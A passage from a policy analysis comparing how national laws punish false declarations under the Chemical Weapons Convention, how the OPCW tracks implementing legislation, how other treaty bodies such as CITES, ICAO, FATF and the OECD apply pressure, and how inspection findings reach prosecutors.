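The British Act of 1996 requires knowledge that the statement is false. The UK's nuclear law, Australia and Kiribati also accept recklessness, which roughly means being aware of a real risk that the statement is false and making it anyway. Suppose an engineer tells a manager that the flow meter has been reading low, and the manager reports its figure without checking. He does not know the figure is wrong, so he has a good defence under the 1996 Act, but he is probably guilty under the others. India's *Chemical Weapons Convention Act, 2000* goes further and forbids giving information that a person has "reasonable cause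 to believe" is false. That would cover a manager who received the engineer's warning and never thought about it.

Section 1001 is the most demanding of these laws. Since 2014 the US Justice Department has accepted that "willfully" requires proof that the accused knew his conduct was unlawful, though not that he knew which statute he was breaking. This is seldom hard to prove when someone has falsified an official form that warns about false statements, but it may be when the lie was a casual answer during a visit.

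The best reason to include recklessness is that large firms divide knowledge among many people. The person who signs rarely measures anything, and if the offence covers only knowing falsehoods, that person has a reason not to ask questions. But production figures often involve estimates, and managers who fear prison for an error may stop discussing doubtful numbers in writing or delay admitting that last year's figure was wrong. Both concerns seem well founded. Recklessness is probably the right threshold for a crime, with administrative fines for plain carelessness.

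Where an offence places the words about a person's state of mind also matters. Section 80(1) of Australia's 1994 text covers a person who "intentionally or recklessly makes a statement" that is false. Almost everyone who makes a statement does so intentionally, so a literal reading would convict an honest manager who misread a gauge. A court would probably reject that reading, but section 80(2), on documents, avoids the problem by requiring that the person gave the document "knowing or reckless that" it was false. Kiribati's wording is similar.

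### Mistakes that come to light later

Suppose the manager reports 9 and learns three months later that the true figure was 14. An offence of making a false statement does not cover his report, because he believed the number when he gave it. If he then keeps quiet, he commits a crime only if the law requires him to correct the report.

A provision in UK law and one in German law come close to a general duty to correct a false figure, but neither creates one. The UK's nuclear law allows regulations that require people to report changes in their circumstances. Germany's 2024 law requires importers and exporters to help resolve differences between the quantities declared by Germany and by a trading partner. According to the government's bill, the *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Ausführungsgesetzes zum Chemiewaffenübereinkommen sowie außenwirtschaftlicher Vorschriften* (Bundestag, 2023),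 they were already doing most of this voluntarily.

A drafter could require correction within, say, 30 days of learning of the error and make it an offence to knowingly miss the deadline. The prosecutor would then have to prove when the accused learned of the error, which will often mean finding the message in which he was told. The statute could also protect firms that correct a report from prosecution for the original. This encourages honesty, but it lets a deliberate liar wait to see whether inspectors are coming before correcting the report. The protection should therefore end once the firm learns of an inspection or investigation.

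### Penalties

The maximum prison term for an express false-statement offence is two years under both British laws and in Australia. In Kiribati it is one year, or a fine of $100,000. Canada's Act has a single penalty clause for all its offences. In a summary trial, the simpler procedure for less serious cases, the court can impose up to 18 months and C$5,000. After a full trial on indictment, the maximum is five years and C$500,000. A false statement to an inspector therefore carries the same maximum as possession of a chemical weapon, and the judge has to distinguish between them when sentencing.

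Extradition treaties often exclude offences that carry less than a year in prison, so a suspect who faces only a fine may avoid extradition by moving abroad. Maximum penalties also indicate what a legislature worried about. Under the U.S. Code, an official who wrongly discloses a chemical firm's confidential information faces up to five years in prison, while a firm's employee who wilfully withholds a required report faces up to one.

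Germany shows how much false reporting a state can deal with outside criminal law. The government's 1994 implementing bill, the *Entwurf eines Ausführungsgesetzes zu dem Übereinkommen vom 13. Januar 1993* (Bundestag, 1994), accepted that the Convention required criminal provisions, but only for "certain" breaches. German regulatory laws commonly treat wrong, incomplete or late reports as *Ordnungswidrigkeiten*, administrative offences punished by a fine. A false production figure may be only an administrative offence. One advantage is that authorities can usually punish negligence as well as deliberate lies. But the manager risks only a fine, which his employer may find a way to reimburse.

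### Companies and the people who run them

A company can only know things through people, so the law has to specify whose knowledge counts. Australia's 1994 Act treats the state of mind of any director, employee or agent acting within their actual or apparent authority as the company's own. The company can escape liability for that person's conduct by proving that it took reasonable precautions and exercised due diligence. Kiribati uses a similar rule without that defence. American federal courts hold a company liable for what an employee does within the scope of the job and at least partly for the company's benefit.

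English law has traditionally been much narrower, attributing guilty knowledge to a company only if someone senior enough to be its "directing mind" had that knowledge. Parliament has been widening the test since 2023, but under the traditional rule the company could be innocent if only a plant manager knew the truth. The manager could also be hard to convict if the notice had gone to the company, because the clause on officers applies only when the company has committed an offence. A statute should therefore have its own attribution rule and not rely on the general law.

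India's Act puts the most pressure on senior people. If a company commits an offence, everyone who was in charge of its business is guilty as well, unless they prove that they did not know or that they exercised all due diligence. Directors and managers are also guilty if the offence resulted from their neglect. This makes it hard for executives to avoid liability by blaming a subordinate, but it reverses the burden of proof for people who may have done nothing wrong, and some constitutional courts would object to that.

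Drafters also sometimes forget to include a penalty that can apply to companies. Section 80 of the Australian Act provides only for imprisonment, but it works against companies because a general federal rule allows courts to convert a prison term into a fine. A country that copied section 80 without such a rule would have no way to sentence companies that committed the offence.

Some states, including Germany, do not recognise corporate crime but can fine a company through administrative proceedings for what its managers did. In Germany, the maximum fine depends on how the law classifies the manager's conduct. If his false report was only an administrative offence, the company's maximum fine is normally the one set for that offence. A treaty on declarations could accommodate such states by allowing non-criminal sanctions against companies, as the OECD Anti-Bribery Convention does.

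### Lies told from abroad

Criminal law normally applies to acts within a country's territory. The Convention requires states to extend their criminal law abroad only for their own nationals' weapons activities, so each legislature has decided whether its offence of false declaration applies abroad. The Australian and Canadian Acts cover their own citizens anywhere, and Canada's also covers permanent residents. Both extensions apply only to individuals with that status, so neither would reach a company, or a local employee who falsified a figure in its overseas office. Singapore's Act also has a section on extraterritorial application, according to the Law Revision Commission.

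Kiribati's law would easily reach that employee. Its courts can try an offence if a citizen or resident committed it anywhere, if the offender intended to commit it in Kiribati, if it originated in or passed through the country, or if the offender is later found there. The Attorney-General must consent to prosecutions for acts abroad. However, section 13 covers only documents prepared under Kiribati's own reporting rules, so a false report to another government would not be an offence under it, even if the liar then moved to Kiribati.

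The same limit affects foreign subsidiaries. India's Act is the only statute here that expressly applies to the overseas "associates, branches or subsidiaries" of its companies. But a subsidiary with a plant in Kenya would have to submit its declarations to Kenya. India's ban on false returns would not cover a lie to the Kenyan authorities, because the lie would not be an answer to an Indian demand for information. To cover such lies, the statute would have to prohibit false declarations to any member state's National Authority. That would be useful where the host state is too weak or too friendly with the firm to prosecute, though the host might resent another country's courts judging declarations made to its own authorities.

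The *Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998* extends its weapons offence to acts committed abroad by or against US nationals. Its reporting offence has no such extension, and American courts presume that a statute applies only within the United States unless Congress indicates otherwise. They have applied section 1001, the general law against false statements, to lies told to US officials abroad, so an American prosecutor would again do better to use that law.

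### Compulsory reports and self-incrimination

Many countries protect people from having to give evidence against themselves, and compulsory reporting can conflict with this protection. For example, a manager who falsely reported 9 last year and truthfully reports 14 this year gives officials a reason to re-examine the old figure.

Legislatures differ on whether a person may refuse to give incriminating answers. Germany's 2024 law allows a person to refuse if the answer would expose him or a close relative to prosecution or an administrative fine, and officials must tell him so. Kiribati's Act does not allow people to refuse, but prosecutors cannot use a self-incriminating statement against the person who made it, "except on a charge of perjury in relation to that statement".

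Neither approach creates a right to lie. In 1969 the US Supreme Court upheld the principle that a citizen may refuse to answer a question or answer it honestly, but may not knowingly answer it falsely. In 2002 the European Court of Human Rights similarly rejected a complaint from a British taxpayer convicted of making a false declaration of his assets, because the false declaration was itself the offence and he had not been required to confess to an earlier one.

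But Kiribati's exception mentions only perjury, and the Act's offence of making a false report is not perjury. A defence lawyer might therefore argue that the false report is inadmissible when someone is tried for making it. That argument should fail, because a report of 9 tonnes does not incriminate anyone on its face, but the drafters could have ruled it out by adding section 13 to the exception.

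Officials lose information under the German approach. Under the Kiribati approach they get the information, but they may be unable to convict someone for the old lie because they need other evidence of it. The Kiribati approach still seems better for a body whose main purpose is to know what exists. Plant records reduce the problem, because the immunity covers only self-incriminating statements and production logs from an earlier year would probably remain usable. Companies are less of a problem in the United States, where only individuals have the constitutional privilege against self-incrimination.

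### When judges read treaty crimes narrowly

A drafter who copies the treaty or uses very broad words to avoid all this detail risks having a court read the offence narrowly, as happened in *Bond v. United States*. Congress had taken its definition of a chemical weapon almost word for word from the Convention. The definition covers any chemical that can cause death, temporary incapacitation or permanent harm, unless the person intends it for a peaceful purpose. Three justices thought that the text plainly covered Bond's doorknob attack, but would have ruled for her on constitutional grounds. The other six found such broad coverage so improbable that they looked for a clear sign that Congress had meant to turn ordinary local assaults into federal chemical weapons crimes, and found none.

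This reasoning applies less strongly to a false-declaration offence. The majority was protecting the states' traditional responsibility for local crime, which does not include reports to the federal government. But a defence lawyer could argue that legislators who passed a chemical weapons law were not thinking about a wrong figure for an ink ingredient. Courts in many countries also resolve doubts about criminal statutes in favour of the accused. The statute should therefore name the false report as an offence and state that the prosecutor need not prove any connection with a weapon. Placing the offence beside the reporting rules instead of in the chapter on weapons also helps.

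### The same false figure under four laws

To keep company law out of the comparison, suppose the manager owns the plant himself. He is a citizen of the country where it stands. He knows he made 14 tonnes, but he signs an annual report to his government giving the figure as 9.

| Law | Likely charge | Maximum penalty | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia, 1994 Act as passed | Section 80: giving a document that he knows is false in a material particular | 2 years in prison | Little, once the true figure is proved |
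| United States | Section 1001 of Title 18: materially false statement | 5 years in prison and a fine of $250,000 | Showing that he knew it was unlawful |
| Canada, as of 2013 | Section 11: failing to provide the prescribed information | 5 years in prison and a fine of C$500,000 | The section does not mention false information |
| India | Section 46: failing to furnish a declaration | 3 years in prison and a fine of 100,000 rupees, plus daily fines if the failure continues | He did furnish a declaration |

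India's Act is unusual because section 12 expressly forbids giving a false figure, but the chapter on penalties has no clause for breaking that ban. A prosecutor would have to argue that making a false declaration amounts to making no declaration. If that failed, the prosecutor could turn to India's general criminal code, which punishes giving false information to a public servant, usually with up to six months in prison. The Act makes the National Authority's staff public servants.

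If the owner instead filed an honest report and told OPCW inspectors that he had made 9 tonnes, Australia's maximum penalty would stay the same. Canada's uncertain case would become straightforward, because its Act expressly covers lying to inspectors. In India, prosecutors could try using section 45, which punishes anyone who "does not comply with the obligations related to inspection activity under the Convention". If a court accepted that lying to an inspector is a failure to comply, the sentence would be at least one year in prison and could be life.

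## Checking whether states have passed the laws

An international body that relies on national offences needs to know which of its members have passed the necessary laws. The OPCW finds out mainly by asking them, and it publishes the totals every year. Readers can get a good idea from these totals of how slowly states turn a treaty into national law, but they can learn much less about whether those laws punish lying.

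### How the OPCW keeps count

Each February or March the OPCW's Secretariat, its permanent staff, sends every member a diplomatic note with two matrices, or grids of legal measures to tick. The first covers the initial measures:

- definitions of the Convention's terms
- controls on scheduled chemicals, including reports of imports and exports
- prohibitions
- penalties
- criminal law that applies to nationals abroad
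- a legal basis for regulations
- a National Authority

The second covers additional measures for states with declarable plants, such as rules requiring firms to report their production and admit inspectors. The Secretariat ends its count on 31 July, and the Director-General reports the results to the Executive Council in time for its October meeting.

The system relies on members to report their own laws. The OPCW's *Overview of the Status of Implementation of Article VII* (2025) records 136 replies from 193 members, the second-highest number ever. In 2014 and 2015, only 53 replied. If a member does not reply, the Secretariat generally leaves that member's status unchanged, so some entries are old. Kiribati and Niue last sent an update in 2010, Comoros in 2011 and Lesotho in 2012. The OPCW lists all four as covering every initial measure, although its members only agreed on the current criteria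 in 2013.

The Secretariat checks some answers by comparing them with earlier ones, asking governments to explain differences and sometimes reading the law itself. By July 2025, 159 members had sent it the text of at least some of their measures. Since February 2020, governments have also been able to reply through an online platform that shows their previous answers, and 40% of the 2025 replies came that way.

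Some states have lost their place in the top category because of these checks. According to the OPCW's *Overview of the Status of Implementation of Article VII* (2019), the Secretariat found that Andorra, Bolivia, Kyrgyzstan and Slovakia had wrongly reported complete laws in earlier years. The total in that category fell from 122 to 119. The OPCW admitted that self-assessment "has not proven to be the most effective means of collecting information", because many governments lack the legal expertise to judge their own laws. Mauritania lost its place in the same way in 2021.

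In 2019, the Secretariat noticed that a few states had changed their answers without giving a reason. A state that repeated the same mistake every year would have been harder to spot.

### From 26 laws to 130

In 1998, the year after the Convention took effect, only 26 of the texts that members had submitted looked comprehensive, and only 18 covered what nationals did abroad. In 2003 the first conference to review the Convention called for a plan of action on national laws. The member states adopted one that October, with the annual conference of November 2005 as the deadline for passing the laws. Most members missed it, and the conference then declared it "imperative" that they act without delay. The OPCW's *Status of Implementation of Article VII of the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2025), which covers the additional measures, still cites that decision in its opening.

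In 2013 members replaced the criteria, which they considered obsolete, so older totals cannot be compared with newer ones. The table gives the position on 31 July of selected years. Its last column counts the states that, according to the OPCW, have full rules for initial declarations, the first declarations a state must make about its chemical industry.

| Year | Laws cover all initial measures | Laws cover some | No laws reported | Full rules for initial declarations |
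|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 107 | 35 | 47 | 177 |
| 2018 | 122 | 33 | 38 | 181 |
| 2019 | 119 | 41 | 33 | 180 |
| 2020 | 119 | 39 | 35 | 163 |
| 2021 | 118 | 40 | 35 | 164 |
| 2024 | 128 | 36 | 29 | 160 |
| 2025 | 130 | 36 | 27 | 159 |

The number of states with complete laws rose by 23 in 12 years, or just under two a year. At that pace the other 63 would need about 33 years, until 2058. This estimate may be too pessimistic, because the Secretariat's corrections held the total down between 2018 and 2021. Since then the total has risen by three a year, and at that rate the last state would have complete laws around 2046. But the remaining states are probably slower to legislate. Five of the 27 with no reported legislation (Equatorial Guinea, Eswatini, Kenya, Niger and Papua New Guinea) have been members since the Convention took effect in 1997.

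Progress varies widely by region. All 23 members in Eastern Europe have complete laws, as do 26 of the 29 in the group of Western European and other states. The figure is 38 of 56 in Asia, 18 of 33 in Latin America and the Caribbean, and 25 of 52 in Africa. Africa also has 16 of the 27 members with no reported laws. Poverty explains only part of the difference, since the wealthy states of Iceland, Kuwait and Brunei all have only partial laws.

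More states have the basic criminal provisions than have complete laws. By July 2025, 150 members reported full penalties for breaking the ban on chemical weapons, and 132 applied their penal laws fully to nationals abroad. Only 118 reported full rules on declaring the production and use of Schedule 2 chemicals, which include thiodiglycol. Many of the others may have nothing to declare. But if someone opened a thiodiglycol plant in one of them, its manager might have no legal duty to declare 14 tonnes of production and might face no penalty for declaring only 9.

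### Why the remaining laws are late

Few governments refuse outright to pass the laws, but drafts stall. Of the 27 states without reported laws, all but Eritrea and Papua New Guinea have told the OPCW that a draft exists. The OPCW's *Overview of the Status of the Implementation of Article VII* (2021) counted 65 states whose drafts were waiting for government approval and only five whose drafts had reached the legislature, so ministries were a much bigger obstacle than parliaments. Four years later, two of those five, the Maldives and the Philippines, had complete laws, while Kuwait, Nigeria and Sao Tome and Principe had partial ones.

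The reasons states give are mostly mundane. Other problems are more urgent, ministries disagree or do not know about the Convention, or an election replaces the people who had been persuaded. Some governments have nobody who can write the bill. Staff turnover is especially damaging. In some cases the Secretariat had helped with a draft more than ten years earlier and had to start again with new officials who knew nothing about it. The Gambia, Niger and Somalia told the OPCW in 2025 that they had dropped their old drafts and would begin new ones.

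A 2004 UN Security Council resolution requires all states to keep chemical, biological and nuclear weapons away from terrorists, and some other states decided to cover the whole subject in one law. The OPCW found that this slowed them down considerably, because a broader law raises more issues to settle.

The OPCW responds by helping states pass the laws. In the year to July 2025 it commented on legislation from six states and held joint reviews of drafts with Namibia and with Sao Tome and Principe. It brought three parliamentarians from the Marshall Islands to The Hague, and it gathered 23 African states for a conference that included role-play exercises on why prosecutors need these laws. This help suits governments that want a law but cannot write one. It does less for governments that do not reply to the OPCW, and only nine of the 27 states without reported laws answered the 2025 questionnaire.

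In 2021 the parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention suspended some of Syria's rights over its use of chemical weapons and its incomplete declaration, but they have never suspended a state's rights for failing to pass the required laws.

### Keeping laws up to date

A law can also fall behind when the treaty changes. In November 2019 the OPCW's members added several groups of chemicals to Schedule 1, including nerve agents of the Novichok type, which attackers had used in the English city of Salisbury the year before. The changes bound every member from 7 June 2020. By July 2025, according to the OPCW, they had taken effect in the national law of only 82 of the 193 member states. Another 12 states were working on this, and the remaining 99 had either not acted or not told the OPCW that they had.

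A statute that refers directly to the schedules in the Convention may need no amendment when they change, and the 82 include states where the changes applied automatically. If the legislature copied the schedules into the statute or its regulations, someone has to amend the copy. Even in Eastern Europe, where every state has a complete law, only 12 of 23 had confirmed that the changes were in force.

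An outdated national list of chemicals weakens the law against false declarations, because a firm can hardly be guilty of misreporting a chemical that national law does not require it to report. A statute that refers to the treaty's list "as amended from time to time" keeps up with changes to the list, but some constitutions do not let a legislature hand over the definition of a crime to an international body in this way. Those states could let a minister update the list by regulation, which is quicker than passing a new statute, but the list will still go out of date if the minister does not act.

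### Why one total fell from 177 to 159

The last column of the table shows 18 fewer states with rules on initial declarations in 2025 than in 2013, almost certainly because the counting changed rather than because states gave up their rules.

In the OPCW's *Status of Implementation of Article VII of the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2015), a tick in this column means that national legislation ensures the state "is in a position to provide all information required for the initial declarations". The 2020 and 2025 editions use the same wording. But a tick was weak evidence of legislation. In 2015, 188 of the 190 members had one, although only 146 had reported laws covering even some of the initial measures. Somalia had a tick without having set up a National Authority. Many ticks may have recorded only that a government had sent in its initial declaration, which it can do without any law.

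Most of the fall happened in one year, between July 2019 and July 2020, when the total dropped from 180 to 163. The online platform opened in the same year. Some individual entries also changed in ways that legislation can't easily explain. The OPCW's *Status of Implementation of Article VII of the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2020) shows Finland with ticks in every column except initial declarations, and by 2025 the missing tick was back. Albania had a full row of ticks in 2020 and none in 2025, though the OPCW still listed its laws as covering all the initial measures. It is very unlikely that Finland repealed its rules and passed them again, or that Albania abolished its own without public comment.

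Even the count of 159 is too high. Eritrea has a tick in one 2025 report, but the OPCW's overview for the same year records that it has no legislation and no draft. Kenya has ticks for production reports and inspectors' access in the first report, but "no legislation" in the overview.

The OPCW counted 103 states as having adopted laws on "all additional measures" in 2021, and 126 as having laws on "one or more" in 2025. Some of the apparent increase probably comes from the looser description.

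### What the totals leave out

None of the indicators covers whether lying on a declaration is an offence. The closest is the one on imports and exports, which includes a sanction for non-compliance. The second matrix has "including penalties" in its headings, but the OPCW explains that a state gets a tick if its laws put it in a position to supply the information. A state could meet that test with a statute that requires firms to report but contains nothing about false reports.

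India and Kiribati show how misleading the second matrix can be. In 2025 India has a tick in every column, although its Act forbids false figures but sets no penalty for them. Kiribati has only partial ticks for declarations and production reports, and none for inspections, yet its Act punishes both false documents and the deception of international inspectors. Anyone comparing the two countries by their ticks would wrongly conclude that a lying manager faces a greater risk of punishment in India.

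The OPCW does not count prosecutions either. A state that has charged ten managers and a state that has never opened an investigation receive the same tick. An unenforced law may still deter some people, and a country with few chemical plants may have no cases to bring. But without figures on cases, other members cannot tell whether a state has little to prosecute or is not trying to enforce its law.

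With little extra work, the Secretariat could also ask each government for the number of the section of its law that punishes a false declaration, the maximum penalty, and the number of investigations and prosecutions that year. The section number matters most because anyone can look it up, whereas a ticked box has to be taken on trust. Members agreed on the criteria in 2013 and would probably have to agree to any change. Some might object to publishing figures that made them look lax.

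### Trade suspensions for missing wildlife laws

Some other treaty bodies put far more pressure on states with weak laws. One is the secretariat of the Convention on International Trade in Endangered Species (CITES), a treaty that protects wild animals and plants through trade permits. Since 1992 the secretariat has graded each party's law itself. It checks whether the law provides for official bodies to run the permit system, bans trade that breaks the treaty, penalises that trade, and allows the goods to be confiscated. Laws that generally meet all four requirements go in category 1, laws that meet some go in category 2, and the rest go in category 3.

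If a party makes too little progress, the CITES Standing Committee can recommend that all other parties stop commercial trade with it in the species the treaty covers. The committee recommended this for Fiji, a large exporter of live coral, in 2002. Fiji passed its Endangered and Protected Species Act the same year.

The threat of a trade suspension works best on countries with something to sell. Somalia was suspended over its legislation in 2004 and was still suspended almost two decades later. By the early 2020s, just over half of the parties had category 1 laws, while two thirds of OPCW members had complete ones. The tests are different, so this does not prove that suspensions fail, but trade pressure has clearly not led every party to pass the required laws.

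Suspending trade would probably do even less for the chemical treaty. The Convention already restricts trade in scheduled chemicals with countries that have not joined, and members could in principle extend the restrictions to members that have not passed the required laws. But according to the OPCW, the small island states that had yet to complete their laws have no large chemical industries and trade few chemicals. A suspension would barely affect them. It might also harm importers who need ordinary industrial chemicals and had no part in the delay.

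CITES also has the same blind spot as the OPCW. None of its four requirements concerns lying on a permit application.

### Auditors instead of questionnaires

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency with 193 member states, has audited governments' safety rules since 1999 rather than relying on their own accounts. Its auditors check a state's aviation statutes and regulations, whether it has enough qualified inspectors, and whether it fixes the problems they find. ICAO publishes each state's results as a percentage. The world average was a little under 70% in the early 2020s.

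If auditors find a serious danger that the state does not quickly correct, ICAO publishes a "significant safety concern", often called a red flag. Thailand received one in June 2015, after an audit that January found weaknesses in how it certified airlines. Japan and South Korea had already blocked new flights by Thai carriers. By October, Thailand's government had created a new regulator by emergency decree to replace its aviation department. The regulator reviewed the airlines again, and ICAO lifted the flag in October 2017.

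The Thai case is strong evidence that outside pressure can change a law quickly. ICAO itself imposed no penalty, but other governments could refuse to let Thai aircraft land, and the damage to a country that depends on tourism added to the pressure.

Audits would cover what the OPCW's matrices leave out, because an auditor could read the offence, talk to the prosecutor and ask for the files. But audits are expensive, and the OPCW's members have never asked it to carry them out. Its inspectors visit chemical plants and have no mandate to examine ministries. Having the Secretariat read every statute itself, as the CITES secretariat does, would cost less. The Secretariat already has texts from 159 members.

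### Lists that banks read

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body, sets standards against money laundering and the financing of terrorism. It and its regional partner bodies send experts from other countries to assess whether each state's laws meet the FATF's 40 recommendations and whether its system works in practice. The FATF then publishes two lists. States on the "grey list" have agreed to fix their weaknesses under increased monitoring. For the few on the "black list", the FATF calls on other countries to take extra precautions or countermeasures.

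After the FATF's October 2025 meeting, 20 jurisdictions were on its grey list and three (Iran, Myanmar and North Korea) were on its black list. The FATF has publicly listed more than 100 jurisdictions since it began the current process, and more than 80 of them have made the required reforms and been removed.

Banks do much of the enforcing by charging more or asking more questions when they deal with listed countries. In a 2021 paper for the International Monetary Fund, Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold estimated that capital inflows fall by 7.6% of GDP on average when a country joins the grey list. The political scientist Julia Morse found that listed countries brought their laws against terrorist financing up to the FATF's standard faster than other countries did.

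Facing a likely listing by the FATF, South Africa's parliament amended several laws at once in December 2022. The FATF still listed the country two months later because it also wanted results, including more investigations and prosecutions of serious money laundering. South Africa came off the list in October 2025 after supplying evidence of those results.

Listing has drawbacks that the drafters of a chemical or AI treaty should take seriously. It can hurt people who have nothing to do with the weakness, such as migrants who pay more to send money home. Governments may also copy a model law to get off the list without adapting it to their courts. The pressure depends on banks and investors reacting to the list, and few banks would change their terms because a country had no offence of misreporting thiodiglycol.

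### Counting the cases

The OECD Working Group on Bribery monitors the 46 parties to the Anti-Bribery Convention, and its method is the most useful model for monitoring laws against false declarations. The group first checks whether a party's statute matches the treaty. In later phases, examiners from two other parties visit the country, meet its police and prosecutors, and ask what has happened to particular allegations. The country under review can dispute the draft report but cannot block it.

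The group also collects figures on how many people and companies each party has punished. By the end of 2018, the parties had punished more than 600 individuals and 200 companies in criminal proceedings for bribing foreign officials, but only about half of the 44 parties at the time had punished anyone. A table of statutes would have shown almost none of this difference, because all 44 had made foreign bribery a crime.

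The United Kingdom is the best-known example of a country that changed its law under this pressure. In October 2008 the group publicly criticised Britain for failing to modernise its bribery laws, and warned that other countries' companies and development banks might check British firms more closely. Parliament passed the Bribery Act in April 2010. Law reformers had been asking for a new statute since the 1990s, so the group's pressure was not the only cause, but it made further delay embarrassing and possibly costly.

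A low number of cases could mean either that companies are honest or that prosecutors are idle. The working group therefore collects press reports of bribery by each country's firms and asks what the authorities did about each one. The OPCW could do something similar with information it already has. When an exporting state and an importing state declare different quantities of the same chemical, at least one of the figures is wrong. Most of these discrepancies are probably clerical, but the Secretariat could ask both governments whether anyone had investigated the cause, and publish how often nobody had.

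## Turning an international finding into a national prosecution

When inspectors discover a false declaration, their evidence has to reach a national prosecutor. An international body makes a referral when it passes that evidence on. The Chemical Weapons Convention has no procedure for referring a firm or its staff. The evidence goes through the plant's own government, and several people along the way can end the case without deciding whether anyone lied.

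Suppose the English plant honestly declared 14 tonnes of thiodiglycol for 2023, but the manager falsely declared 9 tonnes for 2024. The plant is still open to inspection because of its 2023 declaration, and OPCW inspectors arrive in autumn 2025.

### What inspectors do with a wrong figure

*Your company and the Chemical Weapons Convention*, the UK National Authority's guide for firms, explains how inspectors would look for the missing 5 tonnes. They draw up a mass balance, which compares what the plant bought, made and used with what it sold, exported and threw away. At a Schedule 2 plant they do this for the previous three calendar years. If invoices show that the plant sold 14 tonnes in a year when it declared making 9, and stocks do not explain the difference, the declaration is wrong.

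The inspectors then have up to 24 hours to write a preliminary report. They show the draft to the plant and to the British officials escorting them, and both can suggest changes. Before the team leaves, the officials check that it has erased its computers' hard drives and is taking no documents without the plant's consent. In The Hague, the team leader discusses the findings with supervisors and may revise the report. The final version usually follows within two weeks, and the plant and the government can comment again.

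OPCW inspectors have three labels for discrepancies. Small errors, such as an outdated address, need only a correction in the next declaration. A "considerably inaccurate" production figure is an "issue requiring further attention", which the government can settle by sending the OPCW a corrected declaration. The most serious label, "uncertainty", applies if missing records prevent the inspectors from doing the mass balance, or if they cannot see enough of the site.

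The guide warns of prosecution only under the last label, for failing to keep records or admit inspectors. So a manager whose well-kept records prove that his declaration was false can expect a request to correct it, although the false statement is itself a crime. No one in this procedure is responsible for finding out whether he knew the declaration was false.

The inspectors can therefore stop the case by treating the figure as a clerical error, and the National Authority can stop it by accepting the correction without asking how the mistake happened. Usually this is sensible, because small differences are common and most are probably innocent. But the National Authority also has reasons to settle the matter quietly. Its escorts are there partly to protect the firm's commercial secrets and limit disruption, and an unresolved "uncertainty" suggests to every other member that the UK is breaking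 the Convention. If the government itself is lying, as Syria's was, its National Authority will not pursue the case.

### What the prosecutor can refuse

If the National Authority suspects a lie, it has to persuade the police or a prosecutor to take the case. Prosecutors in England ask whether the evidence offers a realistic prospect of conviction, and then whether a prosecution is in the public interest. They would need proof of the true figure and of what the manager knew, and they could reasonably decide that 5 tonnes of an ink ingredient mattered less than their other cases. Prosecutors in Italy have less choice, because the constitution obliges them to pursue crimes.

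Governments sometimes press for a case to end. In December 2006, Britain's Serious Fraud Office stopped investigating arms deals between BAE Systems and Saudi Arabia after Saudi officials threatened to end counterterrorism cooperation. The House of Lords ruled in 2008 that the decision was lawful. The OECD Anti-Bribery Convention forbids prosecutors to consider the national economic interest or relations with another state, but the office had said it acted to protect national security. Governments are unlikely to press for an end to a case against a small chemical plant, but they might do so for a company they consider strategically important.

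Delay can also prevent a prosecution, because American prosecutors normally have five years from the date of a false statement to bring charges. Since Schedule 2 inspections cover the three previous years, a false figure may be nearly three years old when inspectors first see the records that disprove it. If the OPCW and the government then spend a year exchanging letters, prosecutors have about a year left.

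### Confidential declarations

A prosecutor needs documents that firms gave officials in confidence. The Convention's confidentiality annex lets the OPCW release information with the express consent of the state that the information concerns. Without that consent, the OPCW can release little beyond general information, and it may release confidential material only as the Convention requires. Staff also sign secrecy agreements that last for five years after they leave.

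This is a small obstacle for the English plant, because the British government has its own copy of the declaration and the inspection report. It is a bigger one if the best evidence comes from another country. If a German customer had declared importing 12 tonnes from the plant, a British prosecutor would want that customer's records, and the OPCW could not simply hand over Germany's declaration.

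National confidentiality law can block a case too, unless it has an exception for prosecutions. Section 6744 of Title 22 of the U.S. Code protects confidential business information that the government acquires under the Chemical Weapons Convention, but it has a clear exception. Officials "shall" disclose the information to other federal agencies to enforce the chemical weapons law "or any other law". They must also provide it when it is relevant in legal proceedings, while keeping it as confidential as they can without impairing the case. A judge could seal the pages that reveal a firm's recipe.

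Because the rule uses the word "shall", an agency cannot refuse to share the file just to stay on good terms with a company. The rule covers information the government acquires under the Convention as well as the firm's own reports, so it should extend to an inspection report that the OPCW sends to Washington. It does not oblige the OPCW to send anything. The section's criminal ban on wrongful disclosure also applies to OPCW staff, which gives inspectors good reason to be careful about speaking to foreign prosecutors.

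The 2010 OPCW kit has a weaker version. Provision 5.4 allows officials to disclose confidential information to enforce the implementing law but does not require them to.

### Inspectors who do not have to testify

The Convention gives inspectors several of the protections diplomats have, including the right not to give evidence as a witness. The OPCW's Director-General can waive their immunity from a country's courts if he thinks the immunity would impede justice and waiving it would not harm the Convention's work. Any waiver must be express. Provision 4.1 of the kit gives inspectors whatever privileges the Convention does, so states that adopt the kit write these immunities into their own law.

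Immunity protects inspectors from governments that might arrest or harass them over an unwelcome finding. But if it also keeps them from testifying, a court may be reluctant to convict mainly on their report, and European human rights law gives defendants the right to question the witnesses against them.

A Canadian case shows how immunity can complicate a prosecution even when the international body cooperates. The World Bank received tips about bribery in the bidding for work on the Padma bridge in Bangladesh, and its investigators shared what they knew with the Canadian police. The police used this information to get wiretap authorizations, and prosecutors charged former managers of the engineering firm SNC-Lavalin, among others. The accused sought the Bank's files to challenge the wiretaps. In *World Bank Group v. Wallace* (2016), Canada's Supreme Court held that the Bank's archives were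 inviolable and that the Bank had not waived its immunity by cooperating.

The prosecution still failed. In early 2017 the trial judge excluded the wiretaps because he thought the tips behind them were little better than rumour, and the court acquitted the remaining defendants. The Bank had already barred an SNC-Lavalin subsidiary from its contracts for ten years, a sanction that required a lower standard of proof than a conviction. A referral can start a criminal investigation, but the police need to build a case that does not depend on what the international body heard.

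In a chemical case, the obvious witness to replace the inspector is the escort. The kit requires escorts to be present throughout the inspectors' work, and British teams usually consist of two ministry officials and a technical adviser from the defence laboratory at Porton Down. None of them has diplomatic immunity in their own country. They could tell a court which records the manager produced and what he said about them, as long as they had taken notes with a trial in mind.

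### Records collected for another purpose

An inspector needs enough information to judge a declaration, while a prosecutor has to show where each document came from and that nobody has altered it. OPCW inspectors leave most original documents with the firm. The firm's manager also sees the draft report before the inspectors leave, so he knows which invoices are incriminating. National officials who suspect a lie should get copies before the inspectors leave, or serve a notice that day requiring the firm to preserve the originals.

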